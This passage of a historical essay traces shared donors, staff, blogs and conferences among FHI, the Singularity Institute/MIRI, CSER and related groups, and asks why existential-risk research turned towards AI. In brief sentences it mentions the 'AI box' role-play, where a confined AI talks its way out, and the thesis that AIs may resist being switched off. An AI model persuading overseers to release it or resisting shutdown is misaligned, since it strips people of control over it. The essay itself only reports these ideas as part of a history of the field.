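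It is only partial because Tallinn still strongly influences the outcome. His published priorities guide the assessors, although they may recommend applications outside them. The people who run the process also come from the field it funds. Critch was once a research fellow at MIRI, and in early 2021 the fund recommended $898,000 from Tallinn for Critch's research at the University of California, Berkeley. The published list doesn't name the assessors who backed that grant. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few people, but it means assessors and applicants are less separate than the word "independent" suggests.

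Tallinn's early grantees have also become donors. FLI, which he co-founded, received money through the fund in 2019 and 2020 and was one of the fund's donors by the second half of 2023. MIRI also lists $412,252 from FLI.

### A larger shared donor

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell's work with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who had earlier declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, helped to lead the new organization, which could give the institute far more money than any earlier donor had.

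Karnofsky had kept talking to MIRI's staff in the meantime. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a meeting that January in a 41-page transcript and refers to three earlier conversations. These contacts alone don't explain the later grants. Karnofsky had been talking to the institute since at least 2011 without recommending it, so his views or his options must have changed as well.

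By April 2026 MIRI credited Open Philanthropy with donating $15,925,143, more than two and a half times the highest possible combined total for Tallinn, BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy also gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, which made it by far the largest funder MIRI and FHI shared. There was no shared donor on this scale before 2013.

Tallinn and Moskovitz now both give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds in 2026, but its main round alone came to $63.64 million, with both men listed as donors for many of the grants. Their shares varied by grant. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was to receive $3,011,000 from Moskovitz and $178,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge. Atlas Computing was to receive $2,049,000 from Tallinn and $727,000 from Moskovitz.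 An applicant that fails to convince one donor may still convince the other, but both now rely on the same pool of assessors.

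## Shared staff, blogs and conferences

FHI and the Singularity Institute had nobody in common in 2008 and 2009, by the earlier count of official roles. Yet in 2008 Yudkowsky blogged on a site that FHI supported, spoke at FHI's conference in Oxford, and had two chapters in a book that Bostrom co-edited. The two institutes dealt with each other mostly through writing, meetings and the occasional change of job.

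### Overcoming Bias

Robin Hanson started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* on 20 November 2006. He had recently won tenure at George Mason University and, by his own account, began blogging at about the time he became a research associate of FHI. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page, the other main writers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, first posted on 21 and 22 November. Yudkowsky's post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", argued that people can train their minds much as they train their muscles.

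*Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* preserves the names of the 21 contributors listed on an early copy of the site. At least six worked for FHI or soon would, counting Hanson's unpaid post: Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Guy Kahane. Another contributor, Carl Shulman, already knew Yudkowsky. In August 2005 he had taken part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Several of the rest were economists or computer scientists who studied prediction markets, Hanson's speciality, so the list drew as much on his professional contacts as on the old transhumanist circle.

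Most of the 21 wrote little. According to Overcoming Bias' *About*, the blog had a few dozen authors over time, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Bostrom sometimes used it for unfinished work. On 1 January 2009 he posted a proposal that people who are unsure which moral theory is right treat the theories like parties in a parliament. He mentioned that he was working on a paper about it with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but the paper had apparently not come out nine years later.

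Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote for the same blog but disagreed about how AI would develop. In their debate of late 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many systems and firms. MIRI published the exchange, including Hanson's arguments against its central worry, in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which identifies Hanson as an FHI research associate.

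### LessWrong and FHI's sponsorship

Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in February 2009. In a launch notice that *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces, he said some plans had changed after discussion among "Robin, Nick, and myself". Nick was presumably Nick Bostrom.

The new site was easier to join than the old one, and a stranger with no job at any institute could find an audience there in a few weeks. It used software from the discussion site Reddit, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. Anyone who had earned 20 points could post to the main area, from which editors chose pieces for the front page.

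In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Sotala (2011) compared the two institutes to decide which deserved his donations. He reported that LessWrong had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. He also found 59 citations of the 22 journal articles that FHI had highlighted from those years, 39 of them to one paper on cognitive enhancement. Visitors and citations measure different things, and many of the visitors probably never came back. But the blogs reached people who did not read philosophy journals, including Tallinn, who had found Yudkowsky's argument on *Overcoming Bias*.

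FHI's role in *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong is unclear because descriptions of it vary so much. A notice from launch week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), called *Overcoming Bias* "part of" FHI. The blog itself mentioned only "supporting" organizations and stated that none of them had paid anyone to blog. LessWrong's original About page described the site as "brought to you by" FHI, but added that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorsed anything on it. The company Trike Apps hosted and maintained the site.

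Both FHI and the Singularity Institute claimed LessWrong, but Sotala could not work out what FHI had contributed and credited the site to the Singularity Institute alone. A commenter replied that FHI had mainly contributed its endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on the earlier blog. This is probably close to the truth, since FHI's research staff consisted of only Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the period from 2008 to 2010 and had nobody to spare for running a website. The only other contribution on record is Bostrom's part in the planning talks.

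The sponsorship thus resembled an honorary adviser's title. FHI lent Oxford University's name to a new blog, which required almost nothing of it, and gained an audience of possible donors in return. Bostrom answered questions about FHI's finances in a LessWrong thread in June 2011, and another user started a discussion in November 2012 about how much more money the institute could use. But one American who wanted to give to FHI after reading Sotala's comparison found that only people in Britain could donate directly, and he left his existing donation plans unchanged.

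### Oxford conferences and Singularity Summits

Yudkowsky was writing for Bostrom before the blog existed. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* dated 31 August 2006, lists his address as the Singularity Institute in Palo Alto. The chapter's subject was close to the theme of the blog that Hanson started less than three months later.

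The book came out in September 2008 and involved more of the organizations than any other single product of these years. Yudkowsky wrote a second chapter, on AI. Hanson and James Hughes wrote one each, and Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote one together. Martin Rees wrote the foreword, four years before he helped found CSER. Most of the remaining chapters were by specialists in subjects such as volcanoes, asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, who had no other connection to these groups.

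FHI held its conference on the same subject from 17 to 20 July 2008. In an informal survey, the organizers asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100, according to *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*. The conference covered AI among other topics, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. A workshop for people who worked on policy followed on 21 July. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in building an academic community.

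Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started the Singularity Institute's annual Summit in 2006, and it was aimed at a popular audience. The table lists speakers who appear elsewhere in this history.

| Year | Place | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Bostrom, Drexler, Emerson, Kurzweil, More, Peterson, Thiel, Yudkowsky |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Emerson, Goertzel, Hughes, Kurzweil, Omohundro, Peterson, Thiel, Yudkowsky |
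| 2008 | San Jose | Goertzel, Kurzweil |
| 2009 | New York | de Grey, Goertzel, Hanson, Kurzweil, Sandberg, Thiel, Vassar, Yudkowsky |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Goertzel, Hassabis, Kurzweil, Legg, Vassar, Yudkowsky |
| 2011 | New York | Arrison, Kurzweil, Tallinn, Tegmark, Thiel, Vassar, Yudkowsky |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Armstrong, Hanson, Kurzweil, Muehlhauser, Pinker, Tallinn |

FHI's staff and associates spoke in three of the seven years. Most speakers had no tie to any of the organizations, and speaking at a Summit is not evidence of agreement. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written a book against human enhancement, spoke at the first one.

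Oxford later became a regular meeting place for AI researchers. In December 2012 FHI followed a research conference on AGI with its own two-day meeting on the technology's impacts and risks. Goertzel had organized the 2008 and 2009 conferences in that series while he was the Singularity Institute's director of research. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, gave a keynote at FHI's meeting (Omohundro 2012, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*).

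FHI also hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in September 2013, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Eight months later he was on CSER's advisory board. He may have joined through people he met in Oxford, but CSER would have had good reason to ask him anyway, because he co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

### How DeepMind met its investors

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and the AI researcher Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit and also came to look for investment. They were starting DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and wanted to build AGI, a goal few investors at the time would have taken seriously. Thiel was an obvious exception because he was already funding research on making AGI safe.

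Hassabis later said that he had only a minute or so with Thiel at a party during the Summit, and that he used it to talk about chess, which Thiel had played seriously. Thiel invited the founders back to explain their company, and his venture firm invested in it. According to some accounts, Yudkowsky made the introduction.

How the founders reached Tallinn is less clear. He became an early investor too, and by February 2011 he was also giving to the Singularity Institute. He and the founders were mixing with the same people within months of each other, so an introduction through the institute's circle is likely, though he knew the technology business well enough to have heard of them elsewhere.

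In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at FHI's Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. The programme from the Future of Humanity Institute put three talks from this small world into one afternoon:

- Bostrom spoke on the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine.
- Hassabis followed with a talk on combining neuroscience and machine learning to build AGI.
- Yudkowsky spoke last, after a talk on preserving minds in other materials, and explained why making an AI friendly is "not that simple".

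The programme gives Hassabis's affiliation as University College London, although Sandberg's later report introduces him as being from the newly founded DeepMind. The next day Bostrom led a workshop on part of an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Sandberg recalls that a draft circulated among those attending. Hassabis may not have read it or stayed for the workshop. But he was trying to build AGI, and he had heard, or could easily have heard, the case for worrying about it three years before Google bought DeepMind and the book came out.

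The 2010 Summit probably had the largest practical result of any meeting these organizations held. It was meant partly to warn people about AI, but it helped DeepMind, a company building AI, find money, a result the Singularity Institute's donors might not have chosen. Hassabis apparently thought it was worth traveling to meet Thiel, though DeepMind might have found other backers.

### Staff who moved

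Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the clearest example of someone moving between two institutes. He was FHI's administrator when CSER started in 2012, and he became CSER's founding executive director. Sandberg describes him as instrumental in creating the centre and jokes that he was "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus", which suggests that he did both jobs for some time. In December 2013 he was still answering questions on LessWrong about FHI's need for money.

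Ó hÉigeartaigh already knew how to run a small institute inside a large university when he joined CSER. FHI still had a colleague in him at CSER, which Sandberg calls a sibling institute, with the same core subject but its own approach. Of all the shared people in this period, he was the most directly involved in the daily running of two organizations, and he appeared on neither adviser list.

Mike Treder's move from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to IEET is harder to date. He seems to have belonged to both groups for a while, which would help explain why they held a joint meeting in California in November 2008.

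Drexler, who co-founded Foresight, was taking part in FHI research seminars by May 2012. Beard, who wrote the history of the field with Torres, was a research fellow at FHI until 2016 and then worked at CSER. Beard and Torres's account of Bostrom's influence therefore comes partly from inside the network.

These cases were unusual. Eric Mandelbaum beat more than 170 other applicants to join FHI in June 2010. He wrote mainly about the philosophy of mind and left after about a year for an ordinary philosophy job. Rafaela Hillerbrand stayed less than two years. Sandberg notes that outside faculty members sat on the panels that appointed researchers, which pushed FHI towards candidates whom other academics would recognize. Bostrom therefore could not simply fill posts from the mailing lists. The Singularity Institute had no such panel and brought in 27 visiting fellows from around the world,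 but there is little sign that people regularly moved from there to Oxford before 2013.

### Working together

FHI and MIRI were late to begin joint research. Bostrom wrote a chapter with Yudkowsky and a 2013 article with Muehlhauser, but these were collaborations between individuals and did not require the institutes to share a budget or a plan. In November 2013 FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop, led by MIRI, that brought researchers together to work on the same technical problems. A second workshop followed in July 2014. FHI's Stuart Armstrong then co-wrote "Corrigibility" (2015) with MIRI researchers, on how to design an AI that does not resist correction by its operators.

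MIRI and FHI had been in touch for seven years before they ran a research workshop together. One reason is that MIRI had only just made mathematics its main work. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so before then it had few people who could have taken part.

FHI's ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and effort do the most good, developed mostly in Oxford. LessWrong Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists Toby Ord as an FHI research associate and as the founder of Giving What We Can, a society whose members aimed to end poverty. In a comment on Sotala's post, an employee of the Singularity Institute, a Californian charity, claimed credit for "behind-the-scenes work" to interest that society and the careers charity 80,000 Hours in existential risk. The employee had a reason to make this claim, and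 Ord would already have known about existential risk as an FHI associate.

FHI worked in Littlegate House, an office building in central Oxford that it shared with several small university centres. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent body of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, later took offices there too. The groups grew closer when Nick Beckstead joined FHI in June 2013 to work on long-term priorities in effective altruism, and again in January 2014, when Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both of FHI, helped to start the Global Priorities Project inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sharing a building would have made such projects easier to arrange, but its effect is impossible to measure because informal conversations leave no record.

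### Groups at the edge

Although Humanity+ and IEET had the closest formal ties, they had surprisingly little part in the shared staff, blogs and conferences. Bostrom, IEET's chair, was its only person on the *Overcoming Bias* list, and he wrote there as an Oxford philosopher. Hughes spoke at one Summit and one Oxford conference.

The Singularity Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's 2004 conference and another in Caracas in July 2005, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. After the Summits began, the institute had a larger platform of its own and needed the association's conferences less.

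Lifeboat hardly appears in these channels, although it had signed up hundreds of advisers. Several of them spoke at Summits, but as inventors, researchers or employees of the host. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute started only in 2011 and does not appear in these channels before 2013.

Poor records explain some of this. LessWrong's posts survive, while much of the correspondence between IEET, Lifeboat and the nanotechnology centre was probably in private email. The three groups also had a small network of their own, with IEET's newsletter and a meeting they all hosted in November 2008. But missing emails cannot explain why they barely appear in the Summit programmes or the blog's list of contributors, which name everyone the organizers chose to include.

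Cambridge was peripheral for a different reason. Neither Price nor Rees spoke at a Summit or wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, and Rees's 2008 foreword was the only contribution either man made to these shared projects before CSER. Both had secure academic positions and other places to publish, so until 2012 they could follow the subject without a blog in California or seminars in Oxford.

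## Whether the overlap turned research towards AI

By 2013 AI was central to both the Singularity Institute and FHI. The Singularity Institute had worked on AI from the start, but FHI's first major project, in 2006, was about improving human abilities. By 2012 FHI had hired two technical researchers on AI safety, and its director was writing a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Because FHI changed its focus, it is the best test of whether a small network set the field's agenda.

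There are three obvious explanations for the turn towards AI, and each would leave different evidence. People who shared blogs, conferences and boards may have adopted the priority from one another. Donors who worried about AI may have funded the research they wanted. Or researchers may have compared the dangers and concluded that AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

| If the cause was | FHI should have turned to AI | Other organizations should have |
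|---|---|---|
| Shared people | Soon after its staff met people who already put AI first | Shared the priority wherever they shared the people |
| Donors | After money for AI arrived | Followed their main funder, and stayed broad without an AI donor |
| Argument | When somebody worked through the problem, whoever was paying | Come round to AI once they had studied the case for it |

The arguments about AI and the people these organizations shared overlap as explanations, because the arguments spread through those people. Tallinn, for example, read Yudkowsky's argument on a blog that FHI supported, found it convincing and became a donor.

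### FHI's move away from enhancement

According to Sandberg, FHI gradually settled on three interests: human enhancement and other technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for thinking about such uncertain subjects. Enhancement dominated at first. In the European Union's project, FHI and a neighbouring Oxford centre for practical ethics studied cognitive enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books, a large output for a director and three salaried researchers. Sandberg concedes that they may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants.

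Grants don't explain all of the early interest in enhancement. Bostrom had promoted it since 1998, when he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, so the European Union was funding research on a subject he already cared about. FHI also continued the work for about two years after the grant ended in 2008.

The clearest sign that funding pulled FHI away from its own preferences is a comment from the institute's side in a June 2011 LessWrong discussion. The commenter blamed FHI's research being scattered on a lack of unrestricted funds. Without enough private money, the commenter wrote, "we have to chase academic funding pots" (quoted by Sandberg). The commenter also expected a high fraction of any unrestricted gift to fund work that the Singularity Institute's supporters would consider highly relevant. But the comment was an appeal to readers who worried about AI, and this was the answer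 most likely to bring in donations.

Others in the discussion were more doubtful. One reader could find only Bostrom and Sandberg doing research related to AI risk, plus Hanson if he counted as staff. Another guessed that FHI got one researcher as useful as Sandberg or Toby Ord for every two or three people it hired, and added that a donor could pay for a post specifically on machine intelligence. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey the next, but Sandberg doesn't say who paid for their posts. If private donors did, they influenced FHI's staffing at an important moment, whatever its director already believed.

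Sandberg says FHI left enhancement while academic and public interest was still high, because by 2010 the subject's likely impact looked minor beside that of AI and global catastrophes. Sotala's comparison of the two institutes supports him on the academic interest, since a single paper on cognitive enhancement accounted for most of the citations Sotala found. If FHI had simply followed academic rewards, it would have stayed with enhancement.

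Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI soon became unmanageable. Sandberg recalls that the problem of self-improving AI turned out to be much deeper and broader than expected. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers, and the chapter eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014).

Two claims from this period are central to FHI's case about AI. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals would give a machine the same reasons to do dangerous things, such as acquiring resources or preventing people from switching it off. According to Sandberg, FHI formalized discussions already under way in the young AI safety community. Some of the ideas therefore came from FHI's contacts,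 even if it was Bostrom who decided to spend years on them.

The dates help to separate the explanations:

| Period | Contacts | Money | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | Bostrom draws on Yudkowsky's ideas about AI | – | Bostrom writes about superintelligence and existential risk, before FHI exists |
| 2006–2008 | FHI and Yudkowsky share a blog, a book and a conference | European enhancement grant; Oxford Martin School's first grant | Largely enhancement |
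| 2009–2010 | LessWrong opens, with FHI's sponsorship | About £100,000 a year directly from the School | Bostrom starts his book; enhancement work winds down |
| 2011–2012 | Yudkowsky and Hassabis speak at FHI's first AI conference; Tallinn hopes to meet Bostrom | School's £1.2 million programme on future technology begins | FHI hires Armstrong and Dewey |
| 2013–2014 | FHI hosts workshops with MIRI | The insurer Amlin begins to pay | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
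| 2015–2018 | FHI staff attend FLI's conferences | Large grants from FLI and Open Philanthropy | FHI starts a group on AI governance |

Bostrom encountered Yudkowsky's ideas years before FHI changed direction, and his interest in machine intelligence was older still. In a 1997 paper, written before either man had an institute, he predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Ties this old cannot by themselves explain why FHI changed between 2009 and 2012. But the contact became closer from 2006 to 2008, shortly before Bostrom started the book, so the overlap in people may still be part of the explanation.

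The gifts for AI research whose dates are known came too late to have started the shift towards AI. The £760,000 from FHI's unnamed private donors is a possible exception, because some of it may have arrived by 2011.

The record best supports the view that Bostrom, the director, had long thought AI was important and now had more time for it. The European grant had ended, the enhancement work was finishing, and the School's new programme had a broad subject, "long-range technological change". Under that programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne also produced their much-cited estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs, which had little to do with human extinction. The School's money allowed Bostrom to study superintelligence without requiring anyone to do so.

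Amlin had a more direct effect on what FHI studied. It wanted to know whether insurers could all fail together because they relied on the same imperfect catastrophe models. FHI produced a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg considers the project useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. So a funder could add a subject to FHI's work without making it a lasting priority, while AI remained a priority as one funder replaced another.

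### What *Superintelligence* changed

FHI had already turned towards AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out, and the book mainly affected the institute's income and audience. It became a bestseller, and Sandberg reports that funding rose substantially afterwards. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and a much larger grant in 2018. Together the two grants came to more than three times FHI's listed income for 2005 to 2016.

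Donors therefore explain the growth of FHI's AI work better than its beginnings, and even when they funded that growth, they seem to have chosen an institute whose staff already agreed with them. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's support as unrestricted and says it let staff expand in the ways they thought mattered most. Open Philanthropy did not need to specify AI, because FHI had been working on it for years.

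FHI also used its larger income to widen its research. It set up a biosafety team and a population ethics group, and won a €2 million European Research Council grant to study how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. But the AI governance group, launched in 2017, became the largest team in an institute that peaked at about 40 staff. The turn towards AI was FHI's biggest change, yet none of the mission statements that Sandberg collected from its website between 2005 and 2020 mentions AI.

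### Organizations that kept other priorities

Bostrom co-founded IEET and chaired it in 2008, but under Hughes it concentrated on subjects other than AI. This suggests that sharing people wasn't enough to spread the focus on AI. Donors could still explain the spread, because IEET had no known donor who cared mainly about AI.

Both explanations fit CSER less well. It had Tallinn's money, Bostrom as an adviser and FHI's former administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its executive director, but it worked on biology, climate and other hazards as well as AI. In 2018 six of its researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martin Rees, published a way of classifying global catastrophic risks that does not start from a list of hazards.

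Beard and Torres explain that researchers using the classification ask which critical system a threat would damage, such as the food supply, then how the damage would spread around the world, and finally why people would fail to prevent or limit it. A regional famine may damage the food supply without spreading further. Soot from burning cities could cause global damage, because the atmosphere would carry it everywhere and crops would fail worldwide. The classification does not rank AI above other threats. Ó hÉigeartaigh had brought experience and contacts from FHI to Cambridge, but not a commitment to rank AI first.

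The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also kept its research broad. In 2014 its co-founder Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh, who models the Earth system, wrote a paper combining existential risk with "planetary boundaries", a framework that sets limits on how far people can safely alter the environment. They asked how much change humanity could adapt to, and at what point an irreversible loss would go from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

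The institute had little money, and Tallinn's dated grants to it did not start until 2020. Its breadth is consistent with the donor explanation, because it had no large AI funder to narrow its work. But Baum was a scholar of risk in general, which may explain the breadth just as well. He also had links to FHI, as the lead author of a 2019 paper on humanity's long-term prospects written with Armstrong, Hanson and others.

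Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher who co-wrote that paper, has proposed another reason for the attention to AI. She divides risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks fit neatly into existing disciplines, strike suddenly and involve technology, which flatters human ingenuity. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion and overpopulation, develop slowly, cross many disciplines and come from ordinary behaviour, and research centres are badly organized to study them. On her account, small institutes might have favoured AI even if their staff had never met. But engineered pandemics are also sexy by these standards, so her distinction can't explain why FHI gave AI more attention than biology.

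The priorities of all three organizations matched those of the people who ran them: Hughes at IEET, the Cambridge founders at CSER and Baum at his own institute. The same was true of FHI under Bostrom. Who was in charge seems to have mattered more than a shared adviser, donor or employee, but three organizations are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differed from FHI in several ways at once.

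### Beard and Torres's three waves

Beard and Torres divide the history of existential-risk research into three "waves" by their definitions, values, risk classifications and methods. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. Its researchers looked for the cause of each possible disaster and for ways to remove that cause. The second grew out of effective altruism after 2009. The third came from researchers who stressed the links between global systems and did not share a single ethical theory. Baum and Handoh's paper is an early example, and CSER's classification is a later one.

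Beard and Torres argue that the first wave's values kept its researchers focused mainly on a few risks from technology. Transhumanists wanted the most powerful technologies, which were also the most dangerous, so they needed to learn how to develop them safely. That need would have led Bostrom and Yudkowsky to similar questions even without a shared board or donor.

The second wave had a different reason for choosing AI. Effective altruists compared causes by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one was. As Beard and Torres point out, people could put AI first on these grounds without thinking it the most likely cause of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war is five times as likely as AI to ruin humanity's future, but 1,000 people work on preventing nuclear war and only 10 work on AI. If the two problems are equally tractable, and the value of one more worker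 is the size of the risk divided by the number already working on it, then an extra worker is worth 20 times as much on AI (1/10) as on nuclear war (5/1,000).

By the same reasoning, the case for AI weakens as more people work on it. If 2,000 people moved into AI and nothing else changed, AI would fall well behind nuclear war as a priority. Continued support for AI might then reflect habit, the interests of funders or a higher estimate of the danger, and an outsider couldn't use the framework to tell which.

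The influence of arguments is also hard to separate from the influence of money in the second wave. Beard and Torres consider the influx of resources perhaps effective altruism's most significant contribution to the field. They suggest that some researchers may have kept criticisms to themselves for fear that resources would go elsewhere. If so, the arguments for focusing on AI might have looked more settled than they were.

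The timing again limits how much this can explain at FHI, because effective altruism was only beginning to organize when Bostrom started his book, and FHI already had a similar approach to choosing subjects. Bostrom wrote in FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, that the institute focused on questions where new insights "would bring the greatest payoff" for humanity's ability to navigate its future. Sandberg describes the influence between FHI and effective altruism as mutual.

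Beard and Torres do not claim that the waves were cohesive social groups or that each replaced the last. Many scholars moved from one wave to another, often without noticing much change in their own thinking. The scheme is a history of ideas, and it can't show who persuaded whom.

### Cremer and Kemp on values and funders

The most detailed criticism is *Democratising Risk* (2021), which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote while they were at two of the institutes, FHI and CSER respectively. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is the view that, in some situations, we may be obliged to choose whatever we expect to have the best effect on the distant future. They treat the approach as an ideal type, so a particular author need not accept every part of it.

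Their argument about AI depends on Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Under his 2013 definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never reached "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. People who accept this have a reason not to give up advanced technology permanently. If they also think AI could destroy humanity, they would naturally study how to build it safely.

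Cremer and Kemp see this pattern in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but he recommends research on aligned AI rather than a delay, a moratorium or democratic control. Yet researchers in the same field are often willing to stop or delay dangerous work in biology. This might be because bans are more feasible in biology, but Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing argument for that. They suggest that the difference may come from desire, because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

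Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the values behind the approach. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men. Cremer and Kemp consider it risky to rely on one minority view when studying dangers to everyone, though they don't claim that the view is wrong because few people hold it.

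They counted citations in May 2021 to show how dominant the approach is. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24, a ratio of about 44 to 1. But Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer. Dividing by years since publication gives about 39 citations a year for each of his papers and 8 for the other, or roughly 5 to 1, so his work was still far more influential.

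Cremer and Kemp's evidence on funders is mainly a list, which includes Elon Musk's $10 million for FLI, Tallinn's role in founding CSER and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy to FHI. They calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. AI made up about 59 per cent of the total, although not all of that money was for existential risk. They add that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that wealthy supporters often hold advisory positions.

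These figures show that the field depended on a few rich people, but not that those people chose its subjects. The largest sums came after FHI had turned to AI, and even Open Philanthropy spent about two-fifths of the total on catastrophic risks other than AI.

Tallinn's example counts against the argument about values. In 2011 he put the case to Karnofsky and Price partly in terms of his own risk of dying. That reasoning doesn't depend on transhumanism or on concern for trillions of future people. Someone who cares only about people now alive could put AI first if they thought the danger was large and near. The critics could answer that Tallinn got his estimate of the danger from Yudkowsky, who did hold transhumanist views, but those views don't determine whether the estimate is correct.

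Another reply is that moral communities can specialize. Longtermists are overrepresented in existential-risk research, but other outlooks dominate nearly every other field, so it may do no harm if one small group studies a subject that others neglect. Cremer and Kemp would answer that these researchers also seek political influence. They mention a report by the United Nations Secretary-General that refers to existential risks, and advice from prominent researchers that reached the British government. This seems a fair answer about policy, but it is weaker as an objection to research, because the specialization argument doesn't rule out people with other values studying the same dangers.

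The critics propose separating the ethics of extinction from the scientific study of what might cause it, bringing in people with other views and methods, and letting the public weigh the policies that researchers recommend. They republished the paper in September 2024 in the same anthology as Beard and Torres's history. In the new summary, Cremer and Kemp (2024) link the approach to the interests of elites who are adding to existential risk. Tallinn might fit that description, since he invested early in DeepMind and paid for research on AI's dangers.

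Their case is most convincing on the kind of AI research the field pursued, because the founding definition made it easier to study safe development than to argue for stopping development. They have much less evidence that the network or its funders first put AI on the agenda.

### Evidence since 2024

Recent evidence concerns a much larger community than that of 2013, but it shows how concentrated funding can affect a field already focused mainly on AI. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. The article criticizes Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

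The article describes a small community in which researchers, AI companies and funders share staff, friends and sometimes homes. Its main example is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR began as a project of another research group and has hired from AI companies and from organizations connected to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving.

Transformer also reports a dispute over mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network are doing. The method has attracted many young researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest is misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, donors influenced which AI research people did, decades after the first institutes chose the subject. But this is his opinion, and researchers may simply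 have found the method promising.

Close ties also save time in hiring. The independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that recruiting people he already knew was much easier, because he had to vet strangers. FHI and the Singularity Institute would have had the same reason to hire people they knew when they had only a few posts to fill.

A tightly connected field may also check its own claims too leniently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on safety tests, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks.

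Ten papers is a very small sample. Navaie gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent for the share of papers that cite such a check. Even if a quarter of all alignment papers cited one, a random sample of ten would include none that did about 6 per cent of the time. Navaie coded the papers alone and plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

The pilot did not record who funded the papers or whether their authors knew one another, so it can't link the missing checks to the network. It also had no comparison group. Navaie describes independent verification as limited in mainstream AI research too, so ten ordinary machine-learning papers might have scored no higher.

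## How credit and blame passed between the organizations

An outsider who can't judge an argument about superhuman AI may instead judge the people making it and their associates. This is often sensible, since a journalist with a day to write a story has no time to check the argument but can easily find out that its author works at Oxford. Reputation therefore passes from one organization to another, whether or not the second did anything to earn it. Before 2013 this mostly helped the organizations, because ideas that a small Californian charity had promoted became associated with Oxford and Cambridge. In 2023 the ties between the organizations also spread blame for something Bostrom had written before most of them existed.

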